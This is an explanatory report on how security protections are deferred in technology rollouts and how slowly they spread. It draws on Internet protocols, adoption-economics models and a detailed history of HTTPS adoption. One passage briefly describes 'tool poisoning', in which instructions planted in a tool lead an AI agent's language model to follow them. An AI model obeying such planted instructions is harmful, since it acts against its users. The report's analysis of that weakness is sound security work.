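# Deferred safety features in technology rollouts and how often they arrive

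## What counts as a deferred protection, and how its arrival is measured

Many technologies reach the public before the mechanisms that would make them secure or safe. Engineers built the web without encryption and the Internet's routing without any check on false announcements. More recently, companies released AI agents and chatbots and added safeguards later. A *protection* is a security or safety mechanism that was missing or optional when the product shipped. *Deferral* means shipping the product and postponing a protection that its makers, or informed people around them, already know it needs.

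There is a reasonable case for deferring safeguards, because a maker who waits for the last one may never ship, and safeguards can be added once the product has users. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts how TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that moves data across the Internet, had a rival in the 1980s called OSI. OSI's sponsors wanted a complete formal specification before anyone built anything. Despite backing from the European Community and IBM, OSI lost to the protocols people were already running. Whether deferred safeguards do follow is a factual question about how often they arrive, how long they take, and what prompts them.

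### Kinds of deferral

Sometimes the original design did not include the protection. Trammell (2019) points out in *Optional Security Is Not An Option* that the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce the addresses they can reach, originally could not detect a forged or altered announcement. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, had no encryption of its own when its first specification came out in 1996.

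In other cases, designers specified a protection but made it optional. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which AI agents call outside tools, appeared in November 2024. Four months later, its developers added OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account, as an optional feature. An older example is SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment remotely. Its designers stated that access needed heavy protection but permitted an authentication service that checks nothing. Bellovin (2004), in *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*, reprints his 1989 verdict that this was a bad idea.

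A promise can also carry a date, which makes it possible to tell whether it is late. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, by the end of 2016, and on the first day of 2017 anyone could have counted the sites that did. The team behind MCP's official registry of tools put off source code scanning to later versions of the registry but gave no date, so the scanning can't be counted as late.

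A protection that nobody yet knows how to build belongs in none of these groups. Bucknall and colleagues note that many weaknesses of AI agents have no robust technical remedy yet. In "tool poisoning", for instance, an attacker plants instructions in a tool and the language model follows them. A company that ships such an agent takes a risk, perhaps a reckless one, but it has no finished remedy to defer. What engineers know how to build changes over time, and some protections remain borderline cases for years. Engineers understood early on that digital signatures could secure the domain name system, the Internet's directory of names and addresses, but Bellovin blames part of the slow start on the difficulty of getting the design details right.

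### A few terms

Most Internet protections rely on cryptography. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Julius Caesar reportedly moved each letter three places along the alphabet, so that A became D; the key was the number 3. His correspondents had to know the key beforehand. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in the 1970s, removes that need by giving each party a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

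A *digital signature* uses the same key pair the other way round. The holder computes a value from the message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation that browsers already trust, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name, such as a web address. *TLS*, which Netscape first developed under the name SSL, combines these. The website presents its certificate, the two ends agree on a new key, and they encrypt everything that follows. HTTPS is HTTP sent over TLS.

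Signing data does not keep it secret, but secrecy is often unnecessary. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols*, separates confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) from authentication (the sender is who it claims to be) and integrity (nobody can alter the data unnoticed). In his example of a building with network-controlled heating vents, it doesn't matter who reads the commands, but a stranger must not be able to send them.

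The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the Internet's standards. It has no formal membership and no seats reserved for governments, and the chairs of its working groups judge when there is "rough consensus". It publishes its standards as numbered RFCs (Requests for Comments), a series that also includes procedural rules and essays. The IETF cannot make anyone adopt its standards, so a protection can be a finished standard for decades while hardly anyone uses it.

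### Why the early Internet went without

Trammell gives three reasons why so many core protocols started without security. Engineers, operators and users trusted one another, their computers could not run cryptography, and licensing rules and laws restricted its distribution.

The trust was reasonable at first. The Internet grew out of ARPANET, a network the US Defense Department launched in 1969 so that research computers could share resources. An informal group of graduate students designed its first protocol for communication between computers, and access from homes seemed implausible.

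Computers in the 1980s could encrypt network traffic. The US government had adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1976, five years before the TCP/IP specifications appeared, and the Defense Department used it to encrypt traffic on the trunk lines of its own data network, including unclassified traffic. For everyone else, the obstacles were money and computing time. In *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989), Bellovin called encryption devices "expensive, often slow, hard to administer, and uncommon in the civilian sector". He cited 2.3 milliseconds for one DES encryption in software on a modest processor. DES handles eight bytes at a time, so encrypting a single megabyte would have taken nearly five minutes. Bellovin argued that one encryption per connection was practical even then.

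*Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) includes a history by Bellovin of legal restrictions on encryption. American rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so exporters needed a licence. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher in the late 1970s, the National Security Agency imposed a secrecy order that barred him from even talking about it, and backed down only after devastating publicity. As late as the 1990s, Netscape had to give foreign customers a version of SSL with 40-bit keys. DES had used 56-bit keys, and since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, it had about 65,000 times as many as the export version. The two bodies that steer the IETF objected to such policies in *Cryptographic Technology* (1996), and the US government later loosened its export rules drastically.

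In an interview relayed by The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding “father” Cerf*, Vint Cerf, who helped to launch the network in 1983, puts its missing security down partly to expediency. He said he had already been working on the project for five years.

### The worm and the paper

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989). Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office estimated in *Computer Security* (1989) that the worm infected up to 6,000 machines within hours. University experts cleared most sites in two days and the worm did no permanent damage, but the auditors said a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

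The Morris worm showed that one insider could disrupt a network that ran on good faith. It got in through flaws in utility programs of one family of UNIX systems, as Spafford explains in *The Internet Worm Incident*, rather than through any protection missing from the Internet's protocols. Programmers can patch such flaws. Bellovin's paper, which he had largely finished before the worm struck, dealt with harder-to-repair weaknesses that remain even when every programmer has followed the protocol correctly.

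Bellovin's central example was an attack that Morris had described in 1985. Some systems accepted commands from any machine whose address was on a list of trusted ones. To open a TCP connection, the caller sends a starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends a starting number of its own, and the caller acknowledges that. An impostor who puts a trusted machine's address on the request never sees the server's number, because the reply goes to the real machine. But Berkeley's widely used software raised the number by a fixed amount every second and by half as much at each new connection. The impostor could open an ordinary connection, note the number, calculate the next one, and then send the acknowledgment and a command without seeing the server's reply. Bellovin estimated that even if the number rose as fast as the TCP standard required, a patient attacker would get in within a day.

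The makers knew this form of authentication was very weak, as Berkeley's own manuals had always stated. In January 1995, ten years after Morris's report, Bellovin had to explain in *More on the new CERT advisory* that a new official warning concerned the same attack.

Attitudes changed slowly too. Cornell's commission on the worm still held that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky". After a post-mortem that November, Castro, a US government research chief, circulated recommendations that began with a coordination centre to which site managers could report problems. This improved the response to attacks but did not change the protocols. In April 1995 an IETF meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, agreed to standardise on the best security available, regardless of national policies. Two years later a workshop of the Internet's senior engineers concluded that security "was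 not optional" and had to be part of a design from the beginning (Bellovin, 1998, *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop*). By then the web, email and the routing system were in wide use.

### Three stages of arrival

Schiller openly acknowledges a gap in the rule that came out of Danvers. He insists that every IETF protocol must *implement* strong security so that people can turn it on, but not that they *use* it, since some run their systems in closed environments where security reduces speed and has little benefit.

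A deferred protection arrives in stages. It is *available* when people can use it, *switched on* when they do, and *enforcing* when it blocks whatever fails the check. Years can separate one stage from the next. In 2004 Bellovin described encryption for fetching email as "available but largely unused". In 2019 Trammell reported that about 15% of the networks in the Internet's core checked the origin of route announcements, but that two thirds of those only gave a lower preference to announcements that failed, which left about 5% of core networks rejecting them.

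The *denominator*, the population from which a share is calculated, matters as much as the stage. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 websites that together receive a million visits a day, 600 hold a certificate and can serve encrypted pages to visitors who ask for them. Only 250 send every ordinary visitor to the encrypted version, and just 40 refuse unencrypted connections. But those 250 include nearly all of the big sites and draw 900,000 of the visits.

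| Stage | Sites | Share of sites | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 600 | 60% | 97% |
| Switched on | 250 | 25% | 90% |
| Enforcing | 40 | 4% | 30% |

The share of the web that is encrypted depends on what is counted. A certificate vendor could report 60%, a critic 25%, and a browser company that counts page loads 90%, and all three would be right. The 90% figure is useful to someone who mostly visits large sites, but the operator of a small site learns more from the 25%.

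Real figures diverge in the same way. Trammell reports that HTTPS passed 50% of web traffic in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the same year, half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all. The gap is wider for signatures in the domain name system. By 2016, 89% of top-level domains (.com, .org, the country codes) had signed their records, compared with about 1% of the individual names under .com. Signatures also protect users only if a system checks them, and fewer than 15% of Internet users used a system that did.

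### The case record

Six entries make cases as different as web encryption and chatbot safeguards comparable, and together they form the *case record*.

- *Capability shipped*: the year in which people could first use the product.
- *Protection specified*: the year in which someone published a design, or a promise definite enough to check.
- *Protection usable*: the year in which an ordinary operator could get the protection working at a bearable cost. This can come long after the specification. The IETF published HTTPS in 2000, but for many years a certificate cost money and even skilled administrators struggled to install one.
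- *Half adopted*: the year in which the share passed 50%, with its stage and denominator. Half is an arbitrary line, but a few holdouts can postpone full coverage forever. The entry stays empty if the protection never got that far.
- *Latest share*: the most recent figure, on the same terms.
- *What moved it*: the event or pressure that best explains the rise.

The dates separate delays that a single total would combine. A long wait between shipping and specification suggests neglect or a hard design problem, while a long wait after the protection became usable reflects incentives.

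The entry on causes requires the most judgement. Possible causes include a public attack, a change of *default* (the setting people get without choosing), a *mandate* (a law or binding government order), and pressure from a *gatekeeper* (a firm that many others depend on and that can refuse or penalise those without the protection). These tend to occur close together. Free certificates, browser warnings and the order to US federal agencies all reached the web within a few years, and the adoption curve alone cannot show how much each contributed.

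## Why protection added later spreads slowly

A protection can work well, cost little and still go unused for years, because operators switch it on only if they expect to gain from it. They often expect no gain, because the protection may disrupt many more legitimate operations than attacks, or its benefit may depend on how many others already have it.

### Spurious failures and real attacks

Trammell considers protections that are optional, meaning that operations still succeed without them, and describes each by two probabilities. P is the chance that the protection makes a given operation fail, stopping an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. It depends on how well the protection works and how often attacks occur. Q is the chance of a *spurious failure*, in which the protection blocks a legitimate operation, usually because something is misconfigured. Trammell argues that when Q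 is much greater than P, users have an overwhelming incentive to turn the protection off.

Suppose a company's systems perform a million operations a day, and the protection causes a spurious failure in 1 in 1,000 of them (Q) and stops an attack in 1 in 10 million (P). That is 1,000 spurious failures a day and one stopped attack every ten days, so staff deal with 10,000 false alarms for each real one. Cutting Q a hundredfold would still leave 100 for each real one. Better detection hardly helps, because P cannot exceed the share of operations that are attacks. If the protection already stops half of the attacks, stopping all of them would only double P.

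People who judge an alarm by its accuracy and forget how rare real attacks are commit the *base-rate fallacy*. Trammell cites Axelsson, who studied software that watches networks for intruders and showed that the false alarm rate must be as low as about 1 in 100,000 before a warning is worth investigating. The imaginary company's rate is a hundred times that. Trammell adds that when false alarms are common enough, operators may treat even real alarms as obstacles.

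A count of failures doesn't show how much damage each one does. In the example, the protection is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 10,000 times as much damage as a spurious failure. If a spurious failure wastes five cents' worth of someone's time, the break-even point is $500 per attack, which a bank would easily reach but a recipe site might not. This calculation assumes that one party bears both losses. If the operator handles the complaints while a customer suffers the theft, the operator has little reason to tolerate spurious failures.

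The incentive to switch off protection is even stronger when the fault lies with someone else, because the user cannot fix it. If only one browser refuses to open badly configured websites, its users see that those sites open in other browsers and conclude that theirs is broken. Trammell therefore recommends that competitors introduce such changes together. Automatic configuration also helps by lowering Q, and payments can compensate operators for the remaining failures.

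Operators can also deploy a protection without enforcing it. A protection that only logs or warns causes no spurious failures, but it also blocks no attacks. Trammell sees this caution in core networks that check route announcements but give the bad ones a lower preference instead of rejecting them.

### Waiting for others to move

Many protections have a *network effect*, meaning that their benefit to each adopter depends on how many others have adopted them. A signature on an email is useless if no recipient checks it. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, show how this can keep adoption of a worthwhile protection from getting started.

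In a minimal version of their model, each adopter bears a cost c and receives a benefit of b times x, where x is the share of users who have adopted. Adopting is worthwhile only when bx exceeds c, so x must exceed c/b. If b is 10 and c is 3, the threshold is 30%. If everyone adopted, each user would be 7 better off. But the first adopter loses almost 3, and even at 20% each adopter still loses 1, so nobody adopts. Past 30%, every remaining user gains by adopting, and adoption runs to completion by itself.

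Ozment and Schechter mostly use a benefit curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens. This lowers the threshold, but the first adopter still loses. They also allow costs and benefits to differ between users. Adoption can then spread only if users can join in an order in which each one gains on joining. A few users with unusually high stakes may adopt first, but adoption stops when the next user in line would lose by joining.

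The model assumes that people respond to what others have already done. Ozment and Schechter contrast it with earlier work by the economists Farrell and Saloner, in which firms anticipate one another's decisions. If those firms are alike and know each other's interests, they always adopt the better standard, even when an older one is entrenched. A handful of companies might manage this, but millions of website owners know little about each other's plans.

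Authentication must be more widely adopted before it becomes useful. Suppose Bob checks signatures on his email and receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs everything, but it may well be genuine if she has never adopted signatures. Bob cannot tell which is the case, so he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the benefit of checking signatures, or reject it and cut himself off from everyone who does not sign.

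Rejecting unsigned messages cuts Bob off from people who haven't adopted signing, and this loss shrinks as more of them adopt. The small model can include it as d(1 − x), where d is the loss from being out of touch with everybody. Rejecting unsigned messages is then worthwhile only when x exceeds (c + d)/(b + d). With b and c as before and d equal to 10, the threshold rises from 30% to 65%. The genuine messages that Bob rejects are also spurious failures in Trammell's sense, so Q is at its worst when adoption is low.

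SSH, a protocol for sending commands securely to a distant computer, avoided this problem. Its software records which servers have proved their identity before and checks that they do so again. Organisations also used SSH mainly to reach their own machines, so they got nearly the full benefit without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

### A cliff in the cost of adoption

*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar tipping point in a simulation of the Internet's routing system. Researchers had proposed several secure versions of the Border Gateway Protocol, but Internet providers had adopted none of them.

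The simulation used a map of the networks that make up the Internet and gave a few of them a secure protocol at the start. In each round, each network without the protocol adopted it if doing so would protect enough additional traffic from diversion by a hostile network. The threshold was fixed and represented the cost of switching. The rounds continued until no more networks adopted the protocol.

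Chan and colleagues first tested S-BGP, in which networks sign each step of a route, with the 25 best-connected networks as the initial adopters. Practically every network adopted it when the switching cost was below 0.023, and almost none did when it was higher. At a switching cost of 0.023, a network would adopt S-BGP if this protected at least another 2.3% of its traffic. The abrupt change was hard to predict from the first round, in which the number of networks that joined fell smoothly as the cost rose.

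The same feedback produces both 0.023 and c/b, although the first is a limit on cost and the second is a share of adopters. In the small model, if 5% of users adopt for their own reasons, the rest follow only if c is less than 5% of b, so a protection with a lower c needs fewer of these initial adopters.

Whether adoption succeeds also depends on which networks adopt first. Adoption could succeed despite much higher costs when it started with the 25 best-connected networks than when it started with US government or educational institutions, although those groups were about ten times as large. The best-connected networks carry most of the traffic, so securing them benefits many others.

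Chan and colleagues caution that their threshold cannot be converted into dollars or a forecast because, for instance, they gave every network the same cost per unit of traffic and left out business politics. The abrupt change at the threshold is a more reliable finding, since it appeared in every variant they ran.

### Ways past the threshold

Ozment and Schechter propose six ways to get adoption past the point where it sustains itself.

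| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalties make refusing costlier than adopting | None for the Internet, since no government can bind all of it |
| Partial mandate | An order covers enough users to reach the threshold | Card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS |
| Bundling | The protection comes with something early adopters want | Designers built the encryption standard IPsec into the next version of the Internet Protocol |
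| Adoption within an organisation | One organisation gets most of the benefit internally | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | A group agrees to adopt together | A consortium helps financial firms to coordinate their choice of technology |
| Subsidy | Someone else pays part of the cost | The US Department of Homeland Security funded free software for signing domain names |

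A mandate can benefit users as a whole and still leave some of them worse off. Whoever imposes it must compensate the losers or overcome their resistance. In principle the winners could pay the losers, but the gains often go to so many people, in such small amounts, that nobody can collect the money.

These methods sometimes fail. The card companies' rule reached shops and banks but did not get the rest of the web past the threshold. Ozment and Schechter expected partial mandates, bundling and subsidies together to be enough to get domain names widely signed, though they did not say how soon. Ten years later, hardly any .com names had valid signatures.

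*On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) treats the problem as a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together is stable once everyone does it, but so is hunting hares. The paper proposes two remedies. In the first, an insurer covers the losses of those who commit to adopting. The offer alone may be enough, because it limits the risk even for players who never buy the policy. In the second, players vote, and a "yes" is binding only if the vote is unanimous, so nobody risks adopting alone. The paper proves that these schemes work for rational players with known interests, but on the real Internet, a unanimity rule would let any single holdout block the agreement.

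### Practical and economic obstacles

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to retrofitting into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles include installation work, slower performance, service interruptions and the need to stay compatible with older systems. Economic obstacles, which include the threshold c/b, can persist even when installation is easy and cheap, because those who would have to act gain too little from it.

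The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A free installation tool lowers c and, if it prevents mistakes, Q as well. But it does little to spread a protection that mainly benefits someone other than the person installing it. Spreading that kind of protection takes a payment, a rule or a change of default.

Bucknall and colleagues also point out that buyers may anchor on the price of the insecure version and then refuse to pay extra for security, even if they would have paid the higher price had the insecure version never been sold. If all home routers had always cost $60 and included automatic security updates, a buyer might never have questioned the price. After years of $50 routers without updates, the same buyer sees a $10 surcharge for something invisible, so deferring the protection has made it harder to sell.

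### The case for deferring

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) gives reasons to doubt that designers should include protections from the beginning, even if retrofitting is hard. Thaler and Aboba wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's senior technical body, and based it on case studies of protocols that spread and protocols that did not.

"What Makes for a Successful Protocol?" (RFC 5218) concludes that the most important factors in a protocol's initial success are meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else joins. It lists threat mitigation only among the conditions for "wild" success, when a protocol far outgrows its intended purpose or scale, because attackers often take an interest only after a protocol has enough users to make a useful target.

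In Trammell's terms, P is close to zero at launch no matter how good the protection is, while the protection's costs and spurious failures begin on the first day. A maker who pays for security early may lose to a rival who does not, in which case the security protects nobody. On this view, deferring security is rational, and adding it early could keep a technology from being adopted.

The case studies support only part of that argument. The web became popular without a way to keep credit card numbers secret, and many Wi-Fi networks used WEP, an encryption method with serious flaws. These cases show that a technology can succeed with poor security, but not that good security would have held it back.

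The closest thing to a direct test is the competition between RADIUS and TACACS+, two systems for checking who may log in to a network. TACACS+ supported encryption and was better designed in most respects, yet RADIUS became more widely used. Thaler and Aboba say this happened because RADIUS's specification and code were available early and were openly maintained. They do not blame the encryption in TACACS+.

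SSH gives better evidence that security deters adopters when it is hard to deploy. Its secure competitors offered comparable benefits but needed extra infrastructure that few people could install, such as a central server to authenticate users. SSH accepted a server's key on the first connection. Experts criticised this shortcut, but users liked it, and SSH became more widely used than its competitors. Its first version was open to interception, and the second fixed a number of the first's technical problems.

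### A cheap start and a planned upgrade

Thaler and Aboba tolerate early flaws only if the protocol is extensible enough for someone to repair it. They write that flaws combined with limited extensibility tend "to be deadly". Some early online games, for example, attracted many players but eventually failed because they could not prevent cheating.

Adding protection later is also difficult because an upgrade is easiest while a technology is small, which is when P is lowest and hardly anyone feels the need for it. On 1 January 1983 the operators of ARPANET disabled its old protocol, leaving only TCP/IP in use. Such a "flag day" was manageable because the network had so few machines.

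*Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (RFC 8170; Thaler, 2017) advises designers to plan for a protocol's replacement from the outset, and to develop and test the mechanism by which machines will agree to use the new version. A transition plan should also cover what people currently run, what each party would gain, how to measure progress, what to do if the change fails, and how to inform everyone affected. It needs phases, with criteria for moving from one to the next. The old mechanism might end on a fixed date, as analogue television did in the United States on 12 June 2009, or when its use falls below a stated level.

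Provisions for a later upgrade can stop working if nobody uses them. Thaler compares them to joints that rust. Many programs ignored or misread HTTP's version number, so only a limited range of values worked in practice. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal congestion without discarding data, is a performance feature, but it had the same problem as many protections. The IETF standardised it in 2001, using two bits of an old field in each packet. Some home routers crashed when they received the new signals, and firewalls began to strip the signals out or drop the packets.

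A cautious default setting revived ECN. From the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers used it if the other side requested it but never requested it first, so they ran almost no risk of spurious failures. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014, but most users' computers still did not request ECN.

Thaler warns that running the old and new versions side by side doubles the attack surface, because an attacker can choose the weaker version or force its use by pretending not to support the stronger one. A long overlap also gives people time to install more of the old version, which makes it harder to remove later.

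Even an early transition plan is not enough if adopters have little incentive to switch. IPv6, the successor to the Internet's current addressing system, had a published transition plan within a year of its first specification. Twenty-one years after the specification, the transition was still under way, and Bucknall and colleagues put IPv6's reach at only about half of Internet users in 2026. Websites and Internet providers had little to gain from switching, since everyone could still reach them over the old system. Tax incentives and mandates in several countries had little effect. Progress came partly from World IPv6 Day, when competing companies turned on IPv6 together so that none would lose customers to another if something broke. They had agreed to turn it off at the end of the day, but some left it on after finding no problems.

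The argument for deferral therefore supports launching cheaply without a protection more than it supports delaying that protection indefinitely. A maker can reasonably leave out an expensive protection against attacks that nobody yet mounts, provided that the product includes a tested way to add it and someone has both the power and a reason to complete the upgrade. The argument is weaker for a company that runs its service on its own computers. The company may still face costs and spurious failures, but it can often change the service for all users at once, without waiting for others to adopt the change.

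## Encryption of the web

For its first 25 years, the web carried most pages without encryption. HTTPS was a finished standard by 2000, but its use outside a few special purposes took off only after 2013. In 2019, Trammell expected it to be "a rare eventual success story" among optional protections, and almost every page people load today comes over HTTPS.

### How HTTPS works

Under plain HTTP, requests and replies travel as readable text through every machine on the route, including a café's Wi-Fi router and the Internet provider's equipment. Whoever controls one of these machines can read a password or a search term. They can also swap a download for malware or answer in the website's place, and the browser cannot detect either.

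HTTPS prevents this in three steps:

1. The site's operator creates a pair of keys and applies for a certificate. The organisation that signs it, called a certificate authority, first checks that the applicant controls the web address.
2. When a visitor connects, the site sends its certificate. The browser checks that a trusted authority signed it, that it names the address the visitor asked for, and that it has not expired. If a check fails, the visitor sees a full-page warning.
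3. The site proves that it holds the matching private key, and the encrypted session begins. Both ends reject any message that someone has altered on the way.

Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that an eavesdropper may still learn an HTTPS site's name and the length of the messages, and that HTTPS does not fix flaws in the site itself.

For most of the web's history, a browser tried plain HTTP first when someone typed an address without "https://". A secure site would redirect the browser to HTTPS, but an attacker who intercepted the first request could block the redirect. A site can use HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) to make browsers refuse plain HTTP on later visits. Browsers also have a built-in list of sites for which they refuse plain HTTP from the first visit. A site that uses HSTS has therefore reached the enforcing stage.

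### Why most sites went without

The web appeared in August 1991. Netscape developed SSL in the mid-1990s, mainly to secure web connections, and the IETF published its successor, TLS, in 1999. In May 2000, RFC 2818 described how to run HTTP over TLS. Bucknall and colleagues write that for years afterwards, sites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. Many sites also encrypted their login pages, but little else.

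Network effects explain little of this delay. Browsers already supported HTTPS, so a site that adopted it protected its visitors at once, whatever other sites did. The obstacle was certificates. An operator had to pay an authority, create the keys, install the certificate correctly, and repeat the process before the certificate expired. Even Google had difficulties. Its *Transparency Report* mentions the challenge of managing certificates for Blogger, a blogging service whose users can use their own web addresses.

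Felt and colleagues cite a study by Akhawe and others in which 1.54% of 3.9 billion TLS connections, or about 60 million, produced an error. If most of these errors came from bad configuration, false alarms must have far outnumbered the attacks that HTTPS stopped. Sites still make such mistakes. In March 2026 the data vendor TechnologyChecker scanned 26.1 million active domains for *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) and found broken certificates on 283,317 of them. About half had invalid dates and about half named the wrong address.

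Encryption also seemed to offer little benefit. Trammell recalls that before 2013, most people in the field thought encrypting pages that anyone could read anyway wasn't worth the cost and effort. When a page did contain something private, eavesdropping mostly harmed the visitor, but the site's owner paid for the certificate.

### Half the web, by several counts

HTTPS reached half of page loads on desktop computers in late 2016. Mozilla's Firefox browser passed that mark in October, according to Mozilla statistics reported by Threatpost. Two weeks later, Chromium Blog (2016) reported that desktop users of Google's Chrome browser loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS and spent two thirds of their time on those pages. On Android, HTTPS rose from 42% of Chrome traffic in 2016 to 64% in 2017, according to Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before*.

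Felt and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cisco made the most thorough measurement of this period. In February 2017 they combined statistics from Chrome and Firefox with scans of websites. Two of the lists of sites to scan came from Alexa, a company that ranked sites by traffic.

| Sites counted, February 2017 | HTTPS available | HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa's top 100 | 87% | 23% |
| Google's list of 100 top sites other than its own | 54% | 44% |
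| Alexa's top million | 40% | 10% |
| 101 million server addresses across the Internet | 10% | not measured |

The figure for default HTTPS among Alexa's top 100 sites is low partly because of how the test handled redirects. Twenty of those sites were versions of Google, which supported HTTPS but failed the test because google.com first redirected visitors to www.google.com over plain HTTP. HTTPS support did decline with popularity, from 70% of the top thousand sites to 60% of the top ten thousand and 51% of the top hundred thousand.

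Measuring HTTPS use by page loads is no simpler, because the result depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two users, Alice and Bob, who both search Google over HTTPS and then read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is over HTTPS, or 10%. Bob uses the "Back" button and reloads Google's page before each result, so nine of his 18 page loads are over HTTPS, or 50%.

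Measured HTTPS use also depends on what counts as a page load. Chrome users on Windows in the United States loaded 63% of their pages over HTTPS, or 77% if moves within a page, such as from one Facebook profile to the next, were also counted. In Japan, the same two measures gave 36% and 55%. HTTPS use rose on every measure.

### Six possible causes

Firesheep, a free browser add-on released in 2010, let people with no special skill hijack accounts on a shared Wi-Fi network. Many sites encrypted the login page but then sent the cookie that kept a visitor logged in over plain HTTP, where Firesheep could copy it. The adoption series that Felt and colleagues assembled begin in 2014 or later, so they cannot show what effect this had. Firesheep was not enough by itself to make HTTPS the norm, since *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts HTTPS at only 30–45% of Chrome page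 loads in 2015.

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, which revealed mass interception of Internet traffic. Trammell says that HTTPS adoption then accelerated because engineers now saw an attacker capable of mass interception as realistic. He describes the disclosures as a "call to arms" that united browser makers and website operators.

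The timing is consistent with the disclosures having increased encryption, but there is no good baseline. On a network link in Japan, the encrypted share of web traffic rose from about 20% in January 2014 to about 40% in January 2017, but that series starts after the disclosures. In earlier scans of Alexa's top million sites, the number with certificates rose by 23% between 2012 and 2013, so some growth was probably already under way. The disclosures also worked largely by motivating people to improve tools and change browsers, so adding their effect to the effects of those later changes would count the same sites twice.

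Google began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results, using what it called "a very lightweight signal". The signal was already in place in April 2016, when 30% of Alexa's top million sites supported HTTPS and only 5% used it by default. It may have persuaded some owners who depended on search traffic, but evidently not most of them. Because it applied to all sites at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

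The White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal websites to move to HTTPS by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues list this order among three changes that finally made HTTPS widespread. Its direct effect should be the easiest of the three to isolate, since anyone can compare federal sites with others, but the general adoption curves do not separate the two groups. Felt and colleagues, whose data come from just after the deadline, describe federal technologists as still moving sites "en masse". Federal sites are such a small part of the web that even full compliance would hardly have changed the overall HTTPS share. Any larger effect must have come through example, or through contractors and software suppliers who then offered HTTPS to other customers.

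Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened in 2015, issues certificates for free. A program on the website's server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the address, installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. Automating these steps leaves less room for mistakes.

Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates in January 2017 and 90 million by December 2018. Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of Alexa's top million sites that supported HTTPS rose from 30% to 40%. Felt and colleagues credit this rise to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms, such as Squarespace, that had begun to support HTTPS for the sites they host.

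On Google's list of 100 top sites, HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. The owners of such sites could easily afford certificates. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among these sites to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS, such as Service Workers, which can keep a page usable offline. Free certificates therefore explain more of the increase in secure sites than of the increase in page loads over HTTPS, which depends heavily on the largest sites.

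ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, states that HTTPS already accounted for 39% of page loads when the service began, and that it "can't claim all the credit" for the rise since. Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites. In 2025 it supplied the certificates for 52.6% of the sites examined in HTTP Archive's *Security*, a yearly survey of the web. This market share doesn't show how many sites adopted HTTPS because of Let's Encrypt, since some would have obtained a certificate elsewhere.

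In July 2018 Chrome began to label every plain HTTP page "Not secure". Chrome's HTTPS share on Android had risen by 22 percentage points in the previous year, and at that pace it would have passed 95% in 2019 without the label. Adoption usually slows as it nears completion, however, so the label may have helped to sustain the growth. Comparing HTTPS use before and after July 2018 also wouldn't isolate the effect of warnings, because Chrome and Firefox had begun in early 2017 to warn people who were about to enter a password or card number on an HTTP page.

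Automated programs, or bots, offer a rough comparison because they never see browser warnings. In the third quarter of 2026, 98.9% of requests from people used HTTPS, compared with 88.3% of requests from bots, according to figures that TechnologyChecker took from the network company Cloudflare. The gap is consistent with browser pressure having an effect but does not prove it, since bots visit different sites from people and many run on old scripts that nobody has updated.

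Browser makers also raised the share without any action by site owners. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now try HTTPS first and use HTTP only if that fails. In February 2017, 40% of Alexa's top million sites supported HTTPS, but only 10% redirected visitors to it. A browser that tries HTTPS first also encrypts connections to the 30% that supported HTTPS without redirecting. In principle, loading the same sites with the feature on and off would isolate this effect.

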